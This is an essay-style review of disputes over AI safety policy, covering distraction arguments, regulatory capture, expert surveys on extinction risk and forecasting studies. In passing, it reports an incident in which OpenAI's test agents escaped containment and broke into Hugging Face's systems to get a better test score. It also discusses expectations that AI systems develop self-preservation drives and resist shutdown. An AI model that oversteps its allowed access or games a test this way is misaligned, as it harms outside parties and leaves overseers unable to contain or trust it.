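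In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues ask how the narrower agenda became so influential. They describe an invented but realistic computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and discovers online forums about the future of AI. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. They argue that people who follow such paths form an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. They study four of its activities, which help to sustain one another: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Money from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, also helped the community grow before the exchange went bankrupt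 in 2022. Its members now work across industry, universities and policy organisations, where they can influence decisions about AI.

A close community can still be right. Particle physicists also train one another and read the same papers, but an experiment can prove them wrong. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, so a community that estimates its probability has more need of outsiders to challenge its assumptions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar point more sympathetically, suggesting that researchers who built their own institutions escaped academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

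### Whether people are distracted

The distraction argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people who hear about extinction come to care less about present harm. The second is that newspapers, funders and legislatures may devote their limited space, money and time to the wrong danger, even if the public's concerns don't change.

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

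Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically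 significant.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
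| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI capable of causing existential harm. The ratings of immediate harm should have fallen if the distraction claim were right, but only the rating of impact in the second experiment did, and that drop just missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

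This is good evidence against the claim about individuals, at least for a single reading of five headlines, but it can't show what years of such coverage would do. Rating scales also let a participant give both kinds of harm a 9, whereas an editor who puts one story at the top of the front page has to move another down.

Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Some readers on the other side went further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", but a survey of individuals cannot establish that.

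### Whether institutions are distracted

The most careful treatment of the institutional claim is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a paper by philosophers that reconstructs the argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the paper's conclusion.

In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they call for self-regulation, lets companies direct public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second premise is that these effects would distract from present harm. For each effect, the researchers asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential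 risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

The premise about investment is the weakest. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they are prominent in most industries' policy debates, and tobacco and energy executives usually got their way by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards the future. In 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called the biased pictures from his company's image generator "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Swoboda and colleagues accept that abstract talk about future systems could distract people if a company used it to belittle present harm.

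They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 and vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. This shows that a government can act on present harm while it debates catastrophe. The veto is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the legislature had already spent time on the bill.

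They also reject the assumption that attention to one danger always takes attention away from others. Worry about one danger can make people more interested in others, and rules on current systems may also reduce future risks. But they concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from training data may greatly reduce bias without doing much to prevent loss of control. On balance, they consider the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

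That is a fair verdict on the strong form of the argument, that fear of extinction has crowded out everything else. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that this fear has slowed the growth of interest in AI ethics and funding for it. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that interest, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew, and that ethics organisations kept their funding. We can't tell from these figures whether both would have grown faster if governments and donors hadn't been concerned about superintelligence.

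The evidence on press coverage has a similar gap. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that after ChatGPT appeared, coverage used more language of risk and danger, and journalists referred more often to "AI risks" without saying what they meant. That phrase could mean a biased hiring program or extinction, so its spread doesn't show that one subject displaced the other. The findings do suggest that readers saw more alarming coverage without learning much about what to do.

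*A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post based on its author's own data, estimates that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national bodies began to pay for it. This makes the critics' worry more plausible, because a ministry might otherwise have paid for research on welfare fraud software, while a donor who cares only about extinction probably would not have. To show that ministries funded safety at the expense of such research, someone would have to compare their spending on both and find out where the new money would otherwise have gone. The cuts to trust and safety teams that Lazar and Nelson mention raise the same difficulty, because technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time.

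Distraction can also take a form that a count of bills or budgets would not reveal. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety must cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. Many critics of existential risk welcomed the speech. Chen (2023) was less pleased in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, because Harris had still tied policy to the goal of "safe AI". A government with that goal may regulate deepfakes and biased software without ever asking whether employers should use AI to monitor workers at all.

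### Attempts to join the camps

Two weeks after Harris's speech, Lazar helped bring researchers from both camps together for two days at Stanford. They discussed how AI safety could reduce both present and future harm, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a definition that would remove the boundary between the camps. They count research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. On that definition, someone who studies biased hiring software is already a safety researcher. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that many people in the field don't talk about AI safety this way.

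For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what safety researchers publish. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, then screened 2,783 candidates, kept 383 and sorted these by the risks they address. The largest group was about noise and outliers, meaning bad or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, and it included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety resembles the safety engineering of aircraft or medicines, and that people who equate it with preventing extinction put off researchers who would otherwise contribute.

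The review's count depends heavily on its search terms and sources. A search for "robust" finds a lot of ordinary engineering, though each paper also had to state a need for safe AI. The review left out most papers that were not peer-reviewed and the forums that Ahmed and colleagues studied, where much of the work on existential risk appears. It therefore shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but not what most people who call themselves AI safety researchers work on.

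Kasirzadeh's idea that many smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe gives the camps a more substantial reason to cooperate. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared work on how people and AI systems affect one another. Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute and David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, are among the paper's contributors, so the camp worried about catastrophe is well represented.

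People who fear catastrophe may also have a tactical reason to talk about present harm. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure because people prefer not to think about death and find it hard to connect such warnings with their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups that want stronger rules on AI.

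### The companies' warnings

When company heads signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, DAIR recirculated its reply to the pause letter. Dylan Baker, a DAIR engineer, called the statement self-serving and said it distracted regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, answered that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

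In 2023 DAIR could call the danger hypothetical, but that reply is harder to make to the warnings of 2026, because the attack on Hugging Face made cyberattacks by AI systems a present harm. DAIR's point about accountability, however, fits the incident well. OpenAI built the agents, designed the test and failed to contain them, and people can lose sight of this when they say that the agents "escaped" and "attacked". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) note in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that such active verbs can encourage people to see intention in what a machine does. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that acts with some independence towards goals that people have set.

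The same reasoning is an argument for one of the three steps in Amodei's plan and against the other two. Outside evaluators with access to a company's training would provide some of the transparency that DAIR asked for in 2023. The other two steps are agreements among companies and among governments, and none of the three gives a say to the artists, moderators and gig workers whom DAIR wanted to include.

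## The critics who fear lost innovation and concentrated power

The critics who put present harms first still want more regulation of AI companies, but many investors, free-market researchers and developers of open models think laws made out of fear are the greater danger. They make four arguments: that delay leads to deaths, that alarm about new technology is usually mistaken, that strict rules concentrate power, and that nobody can write good rules for a harm nobody understands yet.

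### The cost of delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His examples were deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He also cited the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. If that holds for AI, delay hurts the public far more than it hurts the companies, though the companies would also bear little of the harm from a catastrophe.

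Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously proposing to slow AI in medicine, and why Andreessen ignored the lives that AI might end. Those lives can easily outweigh the ones that faster AI would save. Suppose, for illustration, that faster AI would save a million people a year. With about eight billion people alive, a one-year delay saves more lives in expectation than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. For someone who accepts Carlsmith's original 5% estimate, the delay would have to remove only one four-hundredth of the risk.

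This calculation doesn't constrain Andreessen, because he thinks the risk is close to zero. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his investment firm a16z published, Andreessen (2023) wrote that AI has no goals and won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". He also called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all, so he would expect an American delay to make the world less safe. But a machine doesn't have to be alive to do harm in pursuit of a target, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face for a better test score. The argument about delay is strong against measures that add little safety, but it can't show that the danger is small, so it doesn't defeat measures that might add a lot.

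### Technopanic

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the word "technopanic" for intense public, political and academic reactions to a new technology. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) traces the current technopanic partly to a February 2023 column in which Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* described how Microsoft's Bing chatbot had tried to break up his marriage. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that a company would normally fix such a bug and apologise to the customer, but this one had become one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. News outlets then competed for the most alarming headline until *Time* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover.

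Weiss-Blatt and her colleagues list signs that a piece of writing belongs to the panic:

- It uses almost religious language about godlike machines or the end of the world.
- It keeps referring to films such as *The Terminator*.
- It calls for sweeping controls, perhaps with surveillance of research or military force.
- It ignores what those controls would cost.

They accept that algorithms can pose real threats and that many critics discuss those threats calmly. Like DAIR, they argue that the focus on catastrophic risk distracts from present harms, but they want less regulation than DAIR does.

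Thierer's favourite example of the harm done by fear is nuclear power. In the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he says that people have "essentially 'precautionary-principled'" it out of existence. He exaggerates, since reactors still run in many countries, but he is right that people notice an accident much more readily than the lost benefits of a power station that nobody built.

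Supporters of the argument from past panics draw on a biased sample of cases. Andreessen relies on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old scares about inventions such as electric light and the car. Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted bad results from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the archive. A collection of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail. That would require collecting warnings regardless of how they turned out, including those about asbestos and leaded petrol. Even if few warnings proved correct, that wouldn't settle whether the warnings about AI are among them.

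The list of signs has a similar limit, because it mostly measures tone. It fits some of Yudkowsky's writing but hardly applies to Carlsmith, who assigned numbers to his premises and explained why he might be wrong. Andreessen has a better point when he asks what evidence would prove the doomers wrong, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. People who favour if-then commitments have tried to answer the second question with capability tests, but the absence of a catastrophe so far is compatible with almost any forecast of one.

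### Power in few hands

In July 2023 Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, attacked a white paper called "Frontier AI Regulation". The paper, many of whose authors were connected to OpenAI or Google, proposed that governments set and enforce safety standards for frontier models, possibly through licences. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that such rules would make matters worse if AI became extremely powerful, a possibility he didn't dispute.

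Howard argued that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and no one can make a pen that can't write a blackmail note. A developer required to guarantee safety can therefore offer the public only a narrow service, such as a filtered chatbot, while its own staff keep the full model. They can retrain it, study how it works inside and use it to build the next one, so their advantage over everyone else grows. Governments would depend on these firms for the knowledge needed to regulate them. Criminals and rival states would try to steal the model, which is easy to copy because it is only a long list of numbers. Ambitious people would try to join the company or the licensing board, which Howard thought might become the most powerful body in the world.

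He also doubted that a compute threshold could work. Volunteers can train a model together over the internet on the graphics chips in their gaming computers, so thorough enforcement would mean watching what people do at home. Thierer shares this fear and thinks policymakers risk replacing a hypothetical danger from AI with a "very real existential risk", namely authoritarian government control of computing and science.

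Howard preferred rules on how AI is used. He would make people who do harm with AI liable, secure sensitive equipment such as machines that print DNA, and require anyone who connects an AI system to critical infrastructure to disclose it. He would otherwise let everyone have the models, arguing that most people are not criminals and would use them to find and stop threats. Yann LeCun, whose laboratory at Meta released models for anyone to download, has also argued that rules on research would leave AI under the control of a few companies.

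The argument is strongest against licences, which let officials decide who may compete, and weaker against a duty to test and report that applies only to the largest developers. Volunteers could avoid a threshold, but that matters little if their models would be far weaker than the ones the law is meant to cover.

Howard's argument that well-meaning users will outnumber malicious ones is stronger for some kinds of attack than for others. Many defenders can repair software faster than a few criminals can exploit it, but one person with an engineered virus may do enormous harm however many well-meaning people have the same model. He also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face fits that claim only if testing a model counts as using it. Rules on use would then have to apply inside the laboratory, which is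 much of what supporters of risk-focused law want.

Fear of concentrated power doesn't necessarily lead to calls for less government, either. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could help people attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier. Repealing a law wouldn't change that, because companies also keep models closed for their own reasons. Konwinski wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with those companies.

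*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which people rely on services they can't inspect, adapt or control. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, also published an argument that concentrated power is itself a fundamental AI risk, and that only wider access can reduce it. The piece noted that a British report on the danger came from the competition regulator, not an AI policy institute. Howard himself described forces that would favour Google without any new law, such as its data and its own chips. Critics who oppose regulation on these grounds therefore have to show how much more concentration the rules would cause.

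### Rules written too early

The policy analyst Dean Ball is more concerned with timing. The day after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, he wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the veto was wise because the bill was "biting off more than it could chew". Most of the public argument had been about liability for large models, but the bill would also have created an industry of AI auditors with its own regulator, protected whistleblowers and made data centres check their customers' identities. Ball thought it revealing that the rule on data centres had hardly been discussed.

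Ball was just as worried about use-based regulation, which Howard recommends. Legislators usually promise to cover only "high stakes" uses, but Ball pointed out that American policymakers count casinos and ballparks as critical infrastructure. Businesses are still learning what AI is good for, and he thought rules for each use would load their experiments with paperwork. California already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Critics of risk-focused law often draw on both Howard and Ball, but they can't adopt both men's remedies.

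*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, makes the old complaint that the instinct to legislate on technology more often than not "outruns its justification". Thierer testified at the congressional hearing *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* that American developers risked being squeezed between European rules and those of states such as California.

Waiting for more knowledge is sensible if the first harm is small enough to learn from, but less so if the harm is irreversible, which was why Musk wanted early rules in 2017. California's governor, whose veto pleased Ball, wrote in his veto message that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Ball suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces and working on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately. These measures would produce some of the knowledge that he thinks legislators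 lack.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen and others also suspect that some companies want to be regulated. They borrow a model from the economist Bruce Yandle, who reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. He was surprised to find that some businesses feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explained this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the laws because they shut competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for something that also enriched the bootleggers. Yandle found the same commercial interest in Magna Carta, which required weavers across the realm to make cloth to the dimensions that London's weavers already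 used. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

In Andreessen's version, the AI Baptists sincerely fear extinction, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the American banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" grew even larger.

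He then applies the model too broadly by calling almost anyone paid to study AI's dangers a probable bootlegger. Yandle's bootleggers gain from the rule itself because it removes their competitors, but a university researcher gains nothing when a start-up closes. If any financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, Andreessen's own would fail too, since his firm invests in AI companies that might have to comply with the rules.

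The model also doesn't show that a rule is bad. Sunday closing laws might have reduced drunkenness even though they made bootleggers rich, and a safety law could prevent a disaster while also helping a large company.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay on his fears about AI. 404 Media quotes him calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups.

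Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Dario Amodei had rejected the charge and that LinkedIn co-founder Hoffman had defended the company.

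A company's denials don't settle Sacks's charge, because a company seeking protection from rivals would deny it too. The charge can be tested only where such a company would act differently from one that mainly fears the technology.

| What to examine | If Anthropic wants protection | If Anthropic mainly fears the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small developers | It resists them or asks for low thresholds | It accepts them where small developers pose little danger |
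| Duties that cost Anthropic more than its rivals | It tries to weaken them | It accepts at least some of them |
| What it tells legislators in private | It asks for different things than it does in public | It asks for the same things |
| Competition after a law takes effect | Start-ups and open developers lose ground | No clear prediction |

SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, as their sponsors had drafted them by 2025, covered only companies that spent at least about $100 million on training. Few start-ups spend that much, so the bills would have been a poor way to crush them directly. But they might have hurt start-ups that build on large open models, by making the developers of those models less willing to release them.

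### Replies from people who accept the risk

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is sceptical of most AI regulation but not of laws to prevent AI catastrophe. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) was puzzled that writers such as Ball and Kevin Frazier, who agree that AI could cause mass deaths and that targeted rules are needed, oppose each bill that would enact them.

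Frazier's main example was New York's RAISE Act. In the version he discussed, a large developer had to publish a safety plan and take "appropriate" measures against unreasonable risks of a disaster that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion of damage. If it didn't, the state's attorney general could sue it for $10 million to $30 million. Frazier objected that the fines might be too small for giant companies and too large for small ones, that the attorney general lacked resources, that important terms were vague, and that there might be too few auditors.

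Salib replied that objections like these would defeat almost any law. Vague wording can even be useful when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because it lets a company choose its own and change them later. This also answers part of Ball's worry about premature rules. Salib thought critics should compare the imperfect bill with the realistic alternative, which was no law. Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Trump administration opposed safety regulation, as Vice President JD Vance had made plain in Paris that February. If bad state laws multiplied later, Congress could still override them.

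That last assurance is the weak part of the argument. Yandle observed that a regulation reached through a fight between rival interests is hard to reform, because someone benefits from keeping it. Still, a light duty to write and follow a safety plan would give those beneficiaries far less to defend than a licensing system would. Salib's case should persuade people who accept the risk, but it gives those who reject it, such as Andreessen, no reason to change their minds.

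Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has tried to make more room for the critics' values. She draws on the writer Virginia Postrel, who contrasted "dynamists", who trust open-ended experiment and correction, with "stasists", who want to control where society is going. Toner takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but she concedes that many proposals for reducing them depend on central control, and she wants safety advocates to look for dynamist ones. Publishing test results fits that aim better than licensing does, because it helps outsiders notice mistakes and doesn't make companies get permission to compete. Dynamism relies on people learning from their errors, so it is less clear what a dynamist should do about a danger that leaves no second chance.

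### Whether the safety movement died

In May 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen thought the argument was nearly over. In *The death of the AI safety movement?*, an extract from his Bloomberg column posted on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement, probably with the pause letter of March 2023. He wrote that senators were now more interested in staying ahead of China, and that the leading companies had all released better models that spring. He expected safety work to continue in other forms, and saw the hundreds of bills pending in the states as the main obstacle to AI development.

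For about a year, events supported Cowen's view. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. But the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence eventually drew more than four times as many signatures as the pause letter. California enacted a safety law for frontier developers, and in 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down. Cowen had also noted that a rush of state laws typically leads to a single federal system, but as of November 2026 supporters of such a system were still asking for one.

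He was right that American politicians would keep putting the race with China first, but wrong that concern about catastrophe had peaked. His narrower claim about "safetyism" is harder to judge. Many people who now want controls on AI are worried about jobs or data centres and have never read Bostrom, so political support for regulation may have revived more than the intellectual movement has.

### A narrow trigger

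After the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections of November 2026, a scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, advised the new Congress to pass only restrained AI laws. Some members had proposed pauses in development, but any bill would have to survive Trump's veto. The scholar opposed a moratorium on data centres and wanted federal law to override state rules, at least on AI development. The scholar would still let the government, under strict conditions, shut down a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

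The libertarian scholar argued that the law should define that risk as objectively as possible, and cited as usable language a draft from Anthropic, the company Sacks had accused of fear-mongering. The draft, which Anthropic had shown to lawmakers, covered material contributions to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

The other conditions limit the president. One named agency would bring the case, and a judge would have to approve the shutdown, with a faster procedure in emergencies. The government would have to prove the danger, rather than the developer having to prove that its model was safe. The Cato scholar feared that officials with wider powers would use them against companies whose models produced speech they disliked, and thought the White House had already treated Anthropic unfairly. The scholar shared Howard's fear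 of concentrated power but would limit the power rather than refuse to grant it.

The scholar also suggested changing liability law. A company is generally liable for harm its employees do in the course of their work, but it may not be liable when an AI agent does the same harm during internal development, as happened at Hugging Face. Making the company pay for that harm would give it a reason to contain its agents, without requiring an official to approve the model.

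The proposed trigger of 50 casualties can be confirmed only afterwards, but a law meant to prevent them has to apply before any occur. A judge would have to decide how likely the casualties must be before the government may act, which would bring back the disputed probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to keep out of policy.

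## Is loss of control a real prospect?

Expert estimates of how likely an AI catastrophe is can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Surveys give a rough idea of how opinion is spread, and two smaller studies have tried to find out why people disagree. A new kind of evidence has also emerged since July 2026, from incidents in which AI agents went beyond the limits of their tests and broke into the systems of real organisations.

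### What researchers answer

The largest survey, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), had responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 15% of those invited took part.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked each participant one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Participants asked how likely future AI advances were to cause either outcome gave a median answer of 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Those asked only about the next 100 years also gave a median of 5%. Those asked about either outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" gave a median of 10%.

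These answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction through AI and so can't be more likely than extinction through AI overall. Different people answered each question, and people tend to choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording mattered even more for dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116.

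A regulator can't use answers this sensitive to wording to determine whether the risk is 5% or 10%, but worry is common even among researchers who think AI will probably turn out well. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

The choice of respondents matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question before the event began. People who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most. The question also differed slightly, and AI had improved a lot in the two or more years between the surveys.

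### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such numbers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. Only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the study, so the averages for that group are based on about ten people at most.

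The answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster see future AI as a controllable tool, and tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that people can always switch it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the other see it as an uncontrollable agent, and expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Over the whole sample, 51% expected such drives and 35% thought people could always turn a misbehaving system off. Most (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but people can be concerned about a risk and still think it remote, and 43% thought the risks overstated.

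Field also tested how well participants knew basic ideas in safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of Bostrom's instrumental convergence or knew only the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Participants who knew such ideas were more worried. Fifteen percent of those familiar with scalable oversight (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

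Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. A sceptic could argue instead that some of the worry comes from unfamiliarity with the technology, because the most worried participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

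One part of the study tested more directly whether doubt comes mainly from ignorance. Participants read either a warning about technology (one was by Stuart Russell) or a news article that mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction. The warnings had no clear effect on their beliefs. If ignorance were the main reason for doubt, a good explanation should have changed some minds, though a short excerpt may not be enough.

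### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, gave the two sides much more time. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were worried about one. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the exercise. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were specialists recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

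For eight weeks, the sceptics and the worried participants read background material, debated online and by video, and summarised one another's arguments. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
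| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement did not come from misunderstanding.

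The organisers also asked for cruxes, meaning questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change the participants' estimates. One of the strongest was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could do things like copy itself independently and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a gap of 22.7 percentage points. That is an average over the possible answers, so a surprising one could matter more. Progress in many ordinary AI capabilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy were weak cruxes, so an impressive new product may do little to settle the argument.

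The table shows that the two groups agreed about how capable AI would become this century. They disagreed about how soon it would go far beyond that, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would still be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Different starting points lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They also placed more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

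In the comments on the institute's summary, one reader defended such arguments by saying that anyone who predicts a break with the past has more to explain than someone who relies on precedent. Another replied that this doesn't make the arguments more reliable, and that their failure to persuade careful forecasters counts against them. It is some evidence, but superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting events 75 years away. The institute also chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so 0.12% and 20% do not represent the middle of expert opinion.

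### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The sceptics in that exercise doubted theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling AI systems, to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

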